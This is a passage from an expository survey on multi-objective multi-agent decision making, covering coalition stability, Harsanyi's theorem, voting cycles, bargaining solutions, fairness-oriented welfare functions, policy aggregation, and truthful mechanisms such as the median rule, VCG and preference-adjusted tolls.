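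The bound also limits only one member's gain, and the others may gain much more. Dana's utility, for instance, rises from 3 to 5.2 when Fay joins her. If the couriers can pay one another, and a unit of utility is worth the same to each of them, Dana can offer Fay up to 2.2 to move, and a moving cost just above 0.2 will no longer prevent the move. The argument is most reliable when agents share the coalition's results and have nothing else to trade.

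### How often stable divisions fail to exist

The theorem guarantees that unstable games exist but doesn't indicate how common they are. For three agents, we can work this out under some simple assumptions. Suppose that working in a pair is always better than working alone or as three, and that each pair's two scores come from the same normal distribution, independently of the other pairs' scores. A stable division then fails to exist only if the agents' favourite partners form a cycle, as the couriers' do. The probability of a cycle is

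1/4 − (1/2π) × [arcsin(r₁₂/2) + arcsin(r₁₃/2) + arcsin(r₂₃/2)],

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between agent i's and agent j's utilities for a randomly drawn vector. If the agents have identical weights, all three correlations are 1 and the probability is zero.

| The three agents' weights on speed | Speed and safety uncorrelated | Correlation of −0.9 between speed and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
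| 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 | 13% | 29% |

With uncorrelated scores, agents with the couriers' weights would almost always find a stable division. When fast pairs are usually unsafe and safe pairs are usually slow, the same weights produce a cycle about eleven times as often. These percentages don't apply to larger teams, which have more possible coalitions and so more ways for a cycle to arise.

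### Finding a stable division by asking

Igarashi and Roijers also looked for stable divisions experimentally. In their setting, everyone can see the coalitions' vectors, but each agent's utility function is private. An agent may be unable to write its function down, but it can say which of two coalitions it prefers. Igarashi and Roijers proposed a best-response search that uses these comparisons. The search found stable divisions in practice, although by the theorem some games have none, and it needed only a few comparisons to find individually stable ones. Rădulescu and colleagues write more cautiously that such a search can "often" find individually stable coalitions when utilities are linear.

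A few questions can be enough partly because the vectors are public. In a team of ten, each agent belongs to 512 possible coalitions. If we knew nothing about what the coalitions offered, ranking them all for one agent could take almost 3,900 comparisons. When the vectors are known, with two objectives and linear utility, the ranking depends only on the agent's weight on the first objective. Each answer shows whether this weight is above or below some cut-off. For example, if Dana prefers (10, 2) to (2, 10), her weight on speed must be above 0.5. The 512 coalitions form 130,816 pairs, so there are at most that many cut-offs. If each question halves the number of cut-offs that remain, 17 questions are enough to locate the agent's weight among them. Finding one stable division doesn't require the complete ranking and may take fewer.

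Such a search also needs a stopping rule. If it let the couriers move whenever they gained, it would cycle through the same three divisions forever. It could stop when a division repeated, or ignore gains below some minimum, which would be 0.2 for these couriers.

The survey leaves open how well this works with non-linear utilities, or when agents are still learning what each coalition can achieve. Learning could matter in the courier example. Suppose Eli and Fay believe their safety score as a pair is 7.5, when it is really 7. Fay then expects 6.9 from working with Eli, more than the 6.8 she would get with Dana, so the division looks stable and they sign. Once they have worked together long enough to learn the true score, Fay wants to leave.

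## Choosing one joint policy by welfare, vote or bargain

The couriers kept changing partners because any of them could leave. Now suppose that a team is permanent, its members know each other's preference weights, and they can make a binding agreement to follow one joint policy. They still have to choose that policy, which they could do by adding up their utilities, voting or bargaining.

### Averaging the weights

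Suppose the team gives each agent i a share of influence λᵢ, with the shares summing to one, and looks for the joint policy with the highest weighted sum of utilities. When utility is linear,

Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ·V) = (Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ)·V.

The right-hand side is the utility of one imaginary agent whose weights are the average of the team's weights. With equal shares, Ana and Ben's average weights are 0.2 for cheapness, 0.25 for the beach, 0.2 for sun and 0.35 for museums. The imaginary agent values each place at half the sum of the friends' utilities, so it prefers the Town, which has the highest sum.

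If both friends' software agents use the averaged weights, they play a common-payoff game, so the friends can train them with any method for teams that maximise a single number.

Raising Ben's share moves the average along the line from Ana's weights to Ben's, so the team chooses the Coast when his share is small, the Town in the middle range found earlier, and the City when his share is large. If the team may also randomise over joint policies, any joint policy maximises the weighted sum for some choice of shares, provided no alternative would make every agent better off. The agents can therefore negotiate over their shares instead of over policies.

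The agents have to agree on a specific joint policy, though. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating a common-payoff game as a single agent's problem doesn't specify which of several equally good joint actions independent learners should pick.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates his theorem for agents that compare policies. The theorem has three premises.

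- Each agent's preferences over lotteries between policies satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The preferences are consistent, very small changes in probability do not reverse them, and an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z. The last condition is called *independence*.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
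- If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that the group's utility is Σλᵢuᵢ plus a constant, with the same λᵢ in every state and for every policy.

Agents with preference weights satisfy the first premise automatically, because their utility is linear in the value vector and a lottery over joint policies has the probability-weighted average of those policies' value vectors. Pareto indifference is hard to object to. Most of the controversy is about the premise that a group should behave like a single rational agent.

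The proof is mainly linear algebra. We write each agent's utilities as a row of numbers, one for each possible outcome. The group also maximises expected utility, so it has a row too. Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every agent is. This is possible only if the group's row is a linear combination of the agents' rows, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses this approach, and notes that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which prompted several later authors to publish their own proofs.

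The three premises allow some λᵢ to be negative. Pitis accepts this deliberately, because a group with one sociopath might want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. Making every λᵢ positive requires the stronger premise that the group prefers any change that benefits some agents and harms none. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also considers impartiality, the premise that the group's ranking stays the same when agents swap utility levels. This makes the λᵢ equal.

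That version assumes that every combination of utility levels is possible, but this is false for large teams that share a reward vector. With 100 agents and two objectives, the utilities of any two agents with different weights determine everyone else's. Many different sets of λᵢ then produce the same averaged weights, and therefore the same choices.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the theorem is robust to small departures from its premises. If the group violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

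### Objections to the sum

The theorem does not determine the λᵢ. Increasing an agent's λᵢ has the same effect as measuring its utility in smaller units. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that we can absorb the weights into the utility functions and use an unweighted sum. If we double all of Ben's utilities, he makes the same choices, but the City now has the highest sum, at 18.4 against 17.4 for the Town.

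Making each agent's preference weights sum to one sets the scale of its utility, because the agent then values the vector (1, 1, …, 1) at exactly 1. When we add these utilities, we therefore assume that every agent benefits equally if all the objectives rise by one point. That assumption may be reasonable, but the agents' choices give no evidence for it.

*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) summarises a related objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They grant that Harsanyi may have shown that the overall good is a sum of the utilities that describe people's choices between lotteries. But they argue that utilitarianism doesn't follow, because he did nothing to connect those utilities to well-being.

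Another criticism concerns distribution, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces it to Peter Diamond in 1967. Suppose that two agents put weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first objective, and the team can choose (10, 0) or (0, 10). Either choice gives one agent 8 and the other 2. A coin toss gives each of them 5 on average, which seems fairer, but the agents' total is 10 in all three cases. A group that is indifferent between the two options but strictly prefers the coin toss violates independence. Defenders of the theorem have to say that such a group is irrational, which is not obvious to me and evidently was not obvious to Diamond.

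The averaging also assumes that all agents discount the future at the same rate. Pitis gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A step of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a step of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00 in total, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20, more than any other plan. But after one step of play, the best plan is again to play once and then work, so the agent puts off work forever and gets 1.00, the worst possible result.

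Pitis proves that if discount factors can differ, no group ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's premises, give every agent some influence and stay consistent over time. Pitis proposes letting the group's reward depend on what has happened so far, which takes one extra parameter per objective. A team whose members share one discount factor doesn't have this problem. The theorem assumes that all agents assign the same probabilities to outcomes, which may be false while they are still learning.

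### Majority votes with two objectives

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the agents' rankings. For example, three agents with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the first objective could vote on the earlier value vectors A = (10, 0), B = (7, 6) and C = (0, 9).

| Weight on the first objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
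| Sum | 10.0 | 19.0 | 18.0 |

B has the highest sum, but C wins a majority vote against either alternative because the agents at 0.1 and 0.2 both like it best. An option that wins every pairwise vote is called a *Condorcet winner*.

With two objectives and an odd number of agents, such a winner always exists, barring ties. The difference in utility between any two options is linear in an agent's weight on the first objective, so it changes sign at most once as that weight rises. A single cut-off therefore separates the agents that prefer one option from those that prefer the other, as in the delivery firm with 100 agents. The agent with the median weight and everyone on at least one side of it prefer the same option, and together they are a majority. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls such preferences *single-crossing* and reports a theorem by Rothstein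 that the median agent's whole ranking is the same as the majority's.

A majority vote therefore picks the policy that is best at the median weight, here 0.2, while the sum with equal shares picks the one that is best at the mean weight, here 1/3. The two methods choose different policies only when the median and the mean fall in different regions of agreement, as they do here because the boundary between C and B is at 0.3.

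The vote doesn't account for how much each agent gains or loses. When the team picks C instead of B, the agent at 0.7 loses 4.0, while the others gain 2.0 and 1.0. But unlike the sum, the vote doesn't depend on the units of the objectives. Suppose we measure the second objective in units ten times smaller, so that B becomes (7, 60) and C becomes (0, 90), and adjust each agent's weights so that its preferences stay the same and its weights still sum to one. The sums are now about 63.4 for B and 72.0 for C, so the choice by sum switches from B to C.

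With an even number of agents, there are two median agents, and options can tie. In a team of two, such as Ana and Ben, a majority vote settles only what they already agree on. The median result extends to more than two objectives if all the agents' weights lie on a straight line, for example if every friend's weights are a mixture of Ana's and Ben's.

### Majority cycles with three objectives

Three agents have weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). They can choose X = (10, 0, 0), Y = (0, 10, 0) or Z = (0, 0, 10), each of which serves one objective.

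| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, agents 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and agents 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Whatever the team chooses, two of the three agents want to replace it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies four conditions, which Sen (2008), in *Social choice*, lists:

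- the rule works for every combination of individual rankings;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group (the *Pareto principle*);
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*);
- no agent is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem applies in full here even though utility is linear, because an agent ranks X, Y and Z in the order of its weights, so every combination of rankings can occur. With two objectives, some rankings are impossible. For instance, no agent ranks B last among A, B and C, because its weight would have to be both above 2/3 and below 0.3. Majority voting works with two objectives because of this restriction.

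Summing utilities avoids Arrow's result by using more information than rankings, but it requires choosing a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that some critics deny that a reasonable procedure must meet all of Arrow's conditions.

Adding a balanced policy with the vector (4, 4, 4) seems to help with the cycle, because it beats each of X, Y and Z by two votes to one. But if the agents may also vote on lotteries, a majority can choose a lottery over the balanced policy.

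| Proposal | Average vector | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: balanced policy | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| X with 36%, Y with 64% | (3.6, 6.4, 0) | 4.08 | 4.20 | 1.72 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| X for certain | (10, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | 3 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| X, Y and Z with equal probability | (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Agents 2 and 3 |

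Three majority votes have left the team with a policy worse than the original on every objective. Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in 1976 for agents that prefer options closer to an ideal point. When policies vary along several dimensions, there is usually no Condorcet winner, and whoever sets the order of the votes can lead the group from any policy to any other. A team with three or more objectives that decides by majority vote should therefore at least exclude dominated policies beforehand and pay attention to who sets the order of the votes.

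### Bargaining

In a bargain, the outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a bargaining problem between two agents by the set of utility pairs they can reach and a *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂), the utilities they get without an agreement. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the same John Nash as the equilibrium, maximises the product of the agents' gains,

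(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two agents with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 choose among A, B and C, and get nothing if they disagree.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Agent at 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Product | 16.0 | 42.2 | 13.0 |

B wins by a wide margin, and it would still win if the agents could also agree on lotteries.

The Nash solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms. First, no other agreement is better for both agents. Second, if the problem is symmetric, both agents get the same utility. Third, removing options that the agents didn't choose does not change the outcome. Fourth, rescaling an agent's utility does not change the outcome either, because doubling one agent's utilities and its disagreement point doubles the product of the agents' gains for every agreement. The agents can therefore reach a Nash bargain without deciding how their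 units of utility compare.

The outcome depends on the disagreement point instead of the scale, and the disagreement point can matter just as much. If the agent at 0.8 could get 6.5 without the other, it would gain only 0.3 from B, and the products of the agents' gains would be 3.0 for A and 1.9 for B. If lotteries were possible, the agents would choose A about 61% of the time and B otherwise. An agent with a good alternative gets more from the agreement, which the team's designer may or may not want.

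In the delivery firm with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the natural disagreement point is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1. Mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 2. If only one agent defects, the other gets 0, less than it would get without an agreement. The Nash solution is therefore mutual cooperation, even if the agents can agree on lotteries.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* replaces the axiom about removing options with a requirement that an agent should not lose when its opportunities improve. It gives both agents the same fraction of the largest gain each could get. For the agents at 0.2 and 0.8, the largest gains are 7.2 and 8.0, and B gives them 86% and 85% of these. To make the fractions equal, they would choose A about 1.5% of the time. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) arrives at this solution from machine learning, where one model has to serve several groups of people.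 The disagreement point is an existing model, and each group's ideal is the model that works best for it.

### Protecting the worst-off agent

The *maximin* rule chooses the joint policy that gives the worst-off agent the highest utility. For the agents at 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest utilities are 2.0 under A, 6.2 under B and 1.8 under C, so maximin also selects B. The rules are more likely to select different policies in an uneven team, such as one with two agents at a weight of 0.9 and one at 0.3.

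| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The three utilities | 9.0, 9.0, 3.0 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.3 |
| Sum | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| Product | 243 | 300 |
| Minimum | 3.0 | 6.3 |

The sum is higher under A, and a majority vote would also choose A. The product and the minimum are higher under B, because A leaves one agent far behind.

A single family of welfare functions connects these rules. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes it as

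W = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

When α is 0, this is the sum. As α approaches 1, it ranks options as the product does, and as α grows without limit, it approaches maximin. In the example, the best choice changes from A to B when α is about 0.43. Every member of the family except the Nash product requires comparable utilities.

A team may not need to agree on α. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute small portfolios of policies that contain a nearly optimal policy for each rule in an equivalent family. For the three agents above, A and B together cover the whole family. B alone is enough if the team accepts a loss of about 4% in the worst case, which occurs when the team cares only about the sum.

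The *generalised Gini* welfare function is another compromise. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 6.0 and B scores 6.6. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it partly because it is simple and partly because changing the weights yields other rules as special cases.

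These rules are harder to optimise than the sum. For the sum, averaging the agents' weights turns the shared vector into a single reward at each step, whereas a product or a minimum depends on the agents' total returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy optimised for the sum at each step generally does not maximise the generalised Gini function.

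The difference between averages and single runs matters here too, even though each agent's utility is linear. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 toss a coin before each run to choose between A and C, the minimum of their average utilities is 4.6, but the average of the minimum utility in each run is 1.9. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that fairness requires maximising the welfare of the average returns. This argument is convincing for a team that repeats its task many times, but less so for one that will run it once.

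### Taking turns

Agents that repeat a task can also take turns getting their favourite. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 alternate between C and A, the average vector is (5, 4.5). B gives (7, 6), which is higher on both objectives, so both agents would rather have B every time. Allotting the turns in proportion to support doesn't help either. The team with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 could choose C two-thirds of the time and A one-third, for an average of (3.33, 6), but B would still dominate it.

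Taking turns is useful when no good compromise exists, as with the seaside village and the old city. If the three agents in the majority cycle can choose only X, Y or Z, rotating among these options gives each agent 3.33 on average, while any fixed choice leaves one agent with 1.

Discounting gives an advantage to whoever goes first. When two agents alternate with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the first agent's turns carry about 53% of the total weight.

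Turn-taking can also be fairer than maximising the sum of utilities in a divided group, because the sum gives the winning side everything. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of one population and 30% of another prefer option *a* to option *b*, and everyone's preference is equally strong. Maximising the sum selects *a* every time, while a rule that weights the two populations' choices equally selects it 60% of the time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) notes that research on proportional fairness in repeated decisions usually allows a different rule at each step, and often uses a memory of earlier rounds to balance whose preferences have been met.

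### Voting over policies

In a problem with many steps, the agents can't list the options and vote, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this problem by representing each policy as the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a geometric body called the *occupancy polytope*, and each agent's average return is linear in the frequencies. An agent's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the agent likes less. This equals the probability that the agent prefers the policy to one drawn at random from the polytope.

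We can work this out for A, B and C by treating them as three actions in a single state. The polytope is then a triangle whose points are the lotteries over A, B and C. The agents with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 prefer B to 72%, 81% and 93% of these lotteries, respectively. The first two agents prefer C to 100% of them, and the third prefers it to 0%.

This affects the *Borda count*, which adds up each option's ranks. If each agent gives 2, 1 and 0 points to its first, second and third choice, C wins with 4 points against 3 for B. With ranks by volume, B wins with 2.46 against 2.00. The volume reflects that B is close to being everyone's favourite. The agents don't need a common scale, because rescaling an agent's rewards leaves its ranks unchanged.

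Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules in this way. Some are *NP-hard* to compute, so no known algorithm computes them in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

| Rule | What it selects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group blocks, when x% of the agents can together veto about x% of all policies | Polynomial time; a solution always exists |
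| Max-quantile | The policy whose lowest rank among the agents is highest | Polynomial time; every agent's rank is at least about 37% |
| α-approval | The policy that most agents rank at α or higher | Easy for α up to about 37%; NP-hard above 87.5% |
| Plurality | The policy that is optimal for the most agents | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| Borda count | The policy with the highest total rank | Unknown; the authors suspect it is NP-hard |

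The running times are polynomial if each volume estimate counts as one step, and a known randomised algorithm makes these estimates efficiently. For the harder rules, Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming, which is often fast in practice.

The max-quantile rule chooses B about 91% of the time and C otherwise. Every agent prefers this result to at least 77% of lotteries over A, B and C, whereas the rule guarantees only 44% for three actions and one state.

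A weakness of ranks by volume is that they depend on how the engineer describes the problem. If the list of actions contains C twice under different names, the team's real options are the same, but more of the volume lies near C, and B's rank for the agent at 0.1 falls from 72% to 52%.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a problem with five warehouses, where a controller can inspect at most one warehouse per step to prevent incidents. Each agent cares about certain warehouses. The paper gives the agents different reward functions, but each function is a weighted sum of the same six quantities, which are the inspection cost and the unattended incidents at each of the five warehouses. The agents therefore share a reward vector but weigh it differently, although one controller takes all the actions.

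When five agents each cared about one warehouse, the max-quantile policy gave them almost equal returns, with a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 is complete equality. The index was 0.29 for the maximin policy and 0.44 for the sum policy, which nearly ignored one agent. With ten agents and random sets of warehouses, the index was 0.06 for max-quantile, 0.21 for maximin and 0.20 for the sum.

These results confirm that the sum and maximin are sensitive to scale, but they are not a fair test of the two rules in general. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents, then judged all the policies by returns rescaled from 0 to 1. Max-quantile is unaffected by these factors by design. A sum or minimum of the rescaled returns would also have been unaffected, but the comparison included neither.

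The voting rules took under ten minutes on a problem with 243 states, six actions and ten agents, after up to two hours of sampling random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms. Teams can reach that limit quickly, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also applies bargaining to sequential decisions. A language model writes a statement for a group of people one word fragment at a time, and each person has a utility for every complete statement. The method finds the lottery over statements that maximises the product of the people's expected utilities, then converts that lottery into probabilities for each next fragment.

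Such a lottery is in the *core*, which here means that no group could do better with its proportional share of the probability. In the majority cycle, the lottery picks X, Y and Z equally often and gives everyone 3.33. Agents 1 and 2 would both prefer a coin toss between X and Y, which would give them 4.5 and 3.5, and they could impose it by majority vote. But two of three agents control only two-thirds of the probability, so the coin toss would give them 3.0 and 2.3, less than they get from the lottery. The running time is polynomial in the number of people and complete statements, but the number of statements grows exponentially with their length.

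Many language models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually by fitting a single reward function to everyone's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Ge and colleagues on the case where each person's reward is linear in an answer's features, just as an agent's utility is linear in the objectives. They construct an example in which everyone prefers one answer to another, but the fitted reward ranks the other answer higher. Averaging the agents' weights can't produce this error, because an agent with the averaged weights prefers any change that the whole team wants.

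## When preferences are private

So far, we have assumed that the team knows its members' preferences. In practice, each agent, or the person it acts for, may be the only one who knows its weights. The team then has to ask for them, and agents can misreport their weights to get the policy they want.

Rădulescu and colleagues suggest estimating each agent's weights and using the average to select a default compromise. The team with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the first objective chooses among A = (10, 0), B = (7, 6) and C = (0, 9). If all three agents report honestly, the average is 1/3 and the team selects B. But the agent at 0.2 can gain by lying, because it values C at 7.2 and B at 6.2. If it reports any weight below 0.1, the average falls below the boundary of 0.3 and the team selects C.

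The agent at 0.7 can respond by reporting 1, which makes the team select B again. If all three exaggerate as much as they can, the reports are 0, 0 and 1, and the team selects B, which happens to be what it would have selected with honest reports. A team with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 would select C if everyone were honest, but its exaggerated reports would also be 0, 0 and 1, so it would select B. The average of such reports depends only on how many agents lean each way.

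### Choosing by the median report

Suppose the team instead selects the policy that is best at the median reported weight. With honest reports the median is 0.2, so the team selects C. The agents at 0.1 and 0.2 like C best, so neither has a reason to lie. The agent at 0.7 would like a higher median, but its report is already above the median, so raising it to 1 would not change the median. It could change the median only by reporting less than 0.2, and that would lower the median.

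The same reasoning works for any odd number of agents with two objectives. We can order the policies that are best for some weight by their score on the first objective. Each agent's utility rises along this order up to its favourite policy, and then falls. An agent that lies on its own can only move the median away from its true weight, so lying never helps it.

A group of agents cannot all gain by lying together either. To lower the median, at least one agent whose true weight is at or above it must report a weight below it, and that agent does not benefit from a lower median. The same reasoning applies to raising the median.

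The drawback, as with majority voting, is that the median ignores how much each agent gains or loses.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median rule, like majority voting, works because some rankings cannot occur when there are only two objectives. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no comparable rule exists when every ranking is possible. If a rule always selects a single option, at least three options can win, and no agent can ever gain by lying, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular agent always gets its favourite. Asking agents for weights or utilities instead of rankings does not avoid this result.

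The theorem applies in full to the earlier team with three objectives and the options X = (10, 0, 0), Y = (0, 10, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 10). The members' weights average 1/3 on each objective, so all three options tie. Agent 1, whose weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), can report (1, 0, 0) instead, and the team then selects Agent 1's favourite, X. Either of the other agents could do the same for its own favourite.

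If a team draws one agent at random and follows its report, no agent gains by lying. But for the team choosing among A, B and C, this lottery produces the same mixture as taking turns in proportion to support, and B dominates that mixture.

### Making honesty pay

Payments offer another solution. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule* (VCG) selects the policy with the highest total of reported utilities, then charges each agent for the loss its report causes the others. The charge is the highest total the others could have had without the agent, minus their total under the selected policy, both calculated from the others' reports.

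With honest reports from the agents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the team selects B and charges the following amounts.

| Agent | Best total for the others without it | The others' total under B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9, from B | 12.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.8, from B | 12.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 15.3, from C | 12.3 | 3.0 |

The agent at 0.7 pays because the other two would have selected C without it. Even after paying, it is better off than under C, because B is worth 4.0 more to it.

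If the agent at 0.2 reports 0 again and moves the choice to C, the other two agents' total falls from 12.8 to 10.8, so the agent pays 2.0 for a gain of 1.0. Lying now leaves it 1.0 worse off.

This holds for every agent and every lie. After the payment, an agent is left with its own utility plus the others' reported utilities, minus an amount that its report cannot affect. It therefore wants the team to maximise that sum, and an honest report makes the team do so. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because it requires that agents could rank the possible results in any order. Here the results include payments as well as the policy, and every agent prefers to pay less, so some rankings cannot occur.

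When agents share a reward vector, the payments have to come from outside it. If the team charged the 2.0 to its shared budget, every agent would bear part of the cost and the one that lied would escape most of the penalty. The agents must also measure their utilities in units of the payment, because an agent's weights alone do not show how much it would pay for a policy.

The money also has to leave the team. If the agents at 0.1 and 0.2 received the 3.0, they could increase it by changing their reports. For example, the agent at 0.1 could report 0.05, which would raise the payment to 3.5 without changing the choice of B.

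Unlike the median rule, VCG is vulnerable to collusion. If the agents at 0.1 and 0.2 both report 0, the team selects C and charges each of them 1.0, so together they pay 2.0 and gain 3.0.

### Road-maintenance tenders

Rădulescu and colleagues describe an application by Scharpff and others to public tenders for road maintenance, where the objectives are low cost and little disruption to traffic. Each contractor knows its own costs, and the payments make reporting them truthfully its best choice, whatever penalty the government puts on disruption. The planner can therefore treat the contractors as one cooperative team, compute a convex coverage set, and let the government choose its weights afterwards, when it can see what reducing delays would cost.

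In this example, the contractors have private information about costs, and the government chooses how to weigh the objectives. In Ana and Ben's case, everyone knows the scores, but the weights are private.

The first of the survey's two conditions for mechanisms of this kind is that the planner must find an optimal or nearly optimal policy. Otherwise, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose the planner misses B when the reports are honest and selects C, which gives the agent at 0.7 a utility of 2.7. If that agent reports 0.8 and the planner happens to find B, the agent pays 3.0 and is left with 6.7 − 3.0 = 3.7. This matters for problems with many steps, where planners often have to approximate.

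The second condition is that agents can state their preferences exactly. Ana may know that she prefers the Coast to the Town without knowing that her weight on the beach is 0.4. If she gives the wrong number by mistake, the rule may select the wrong place.

Truthful mechanisms do not always require linear utility. The survey reports that Grandoni and others designed truthful mechanisms for agents that want to maximize one objective while getting at least a minimum amount of each of the others. These mechanisms also find solutions in a reasonable time.

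### Tolls for drivers who value time differently

A *marginal-cost toll* applies the same principle as VCG by charging drivers for the delay they cause others. Such tolls minimise average travel time when all drivers make the same trade-off between time and money. When their trade-offs differ, drivers may respond to the tolls by choosing roads that do not minimise it.

Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, adjust the toll to each driver's preferences. Let f be the travel time on a road, m the marginal-cost toll, and η the driver's weight on money. The driver pays a toll of m/η + f. Weighing time and money then gives a cost of

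(1 − η)f + η(m/η + f) = f + m,

which no longer depends on η. For instance, if f is 10 and m is 4, a driver with η = 0.5 pays 18 and a driver with η = 0.2 pays 30, but both experience a cost of 14. All drivers therefore compare routes in the same way.

The researchers simulated road networks with 1,700 to 360,600 learning drivers. When the drivers' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the authority kept all the tolls, average travel time was 0.2% above the optimum, compared with 2.0% under two earlier methods.

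Drivers have a reason to exaggerate their weight on money, because a higher η means a lower toll. The system therefore checks every 100 rounds whether each driver's choices match the reported preference, allowing for some exploration, and fines drivers whose choices don't. In a separate test with the same spread of preferences, average travel time was 0.5% above the optimum when drivers were honest, 0.9% when they lied, and 0.5% when they lied but the system checked and fined them.

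The check can miss a lie because the expected route is the one with the lowest f + m, whatever weight the driver reports. A driver with η = 0.5 can report 1, keep driving the route an honest driver would take, and pay 14 instead of 18. This lowers the driver's cost from 14 to 12 and passes the check. Ramos and colleagues prove that drivers do not benefit from lying if the system fines every liar, but a careful liar can avoid the fine. This kind of lie costs the authority money without increasing congestion.

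Another option is to proceed without asking agents for their preferences. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proposes an online learning method for setting tolls when the authority does not know how drivers value their time or where they are travelling.

In both papers, drivers bear their own travel times and tolls, so they do not share a reward vector.

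### Equilibrium without disclosure

Agents might also keep their weights private and still learn to act well. Game theorists model such situations as *Bayesian games*, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Each agent has a *type*, which contains its private information, such as its weights, and a belief about the other agents' types, which is a probability distribution. A strategy specifies what the agent does for each type it might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no agent of any type can raise its expected utility, averaged over the types the others might have, by changing only its own action.

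Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, state three theorems about this equilibrium:

- If agents know only that the others' weights come from a uniform distribution, the equilibrium concept is "inapplicable".
- If agents can observe one another's weights before acting, an equilibrium exists.
- If each agent's weights are a continuous function of its own observations, an equilibrium also exists.

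The last two theorems also assume suitable sets of actions and continuous rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that agents need to know or model one another's utility functions to reach an equilibrium.

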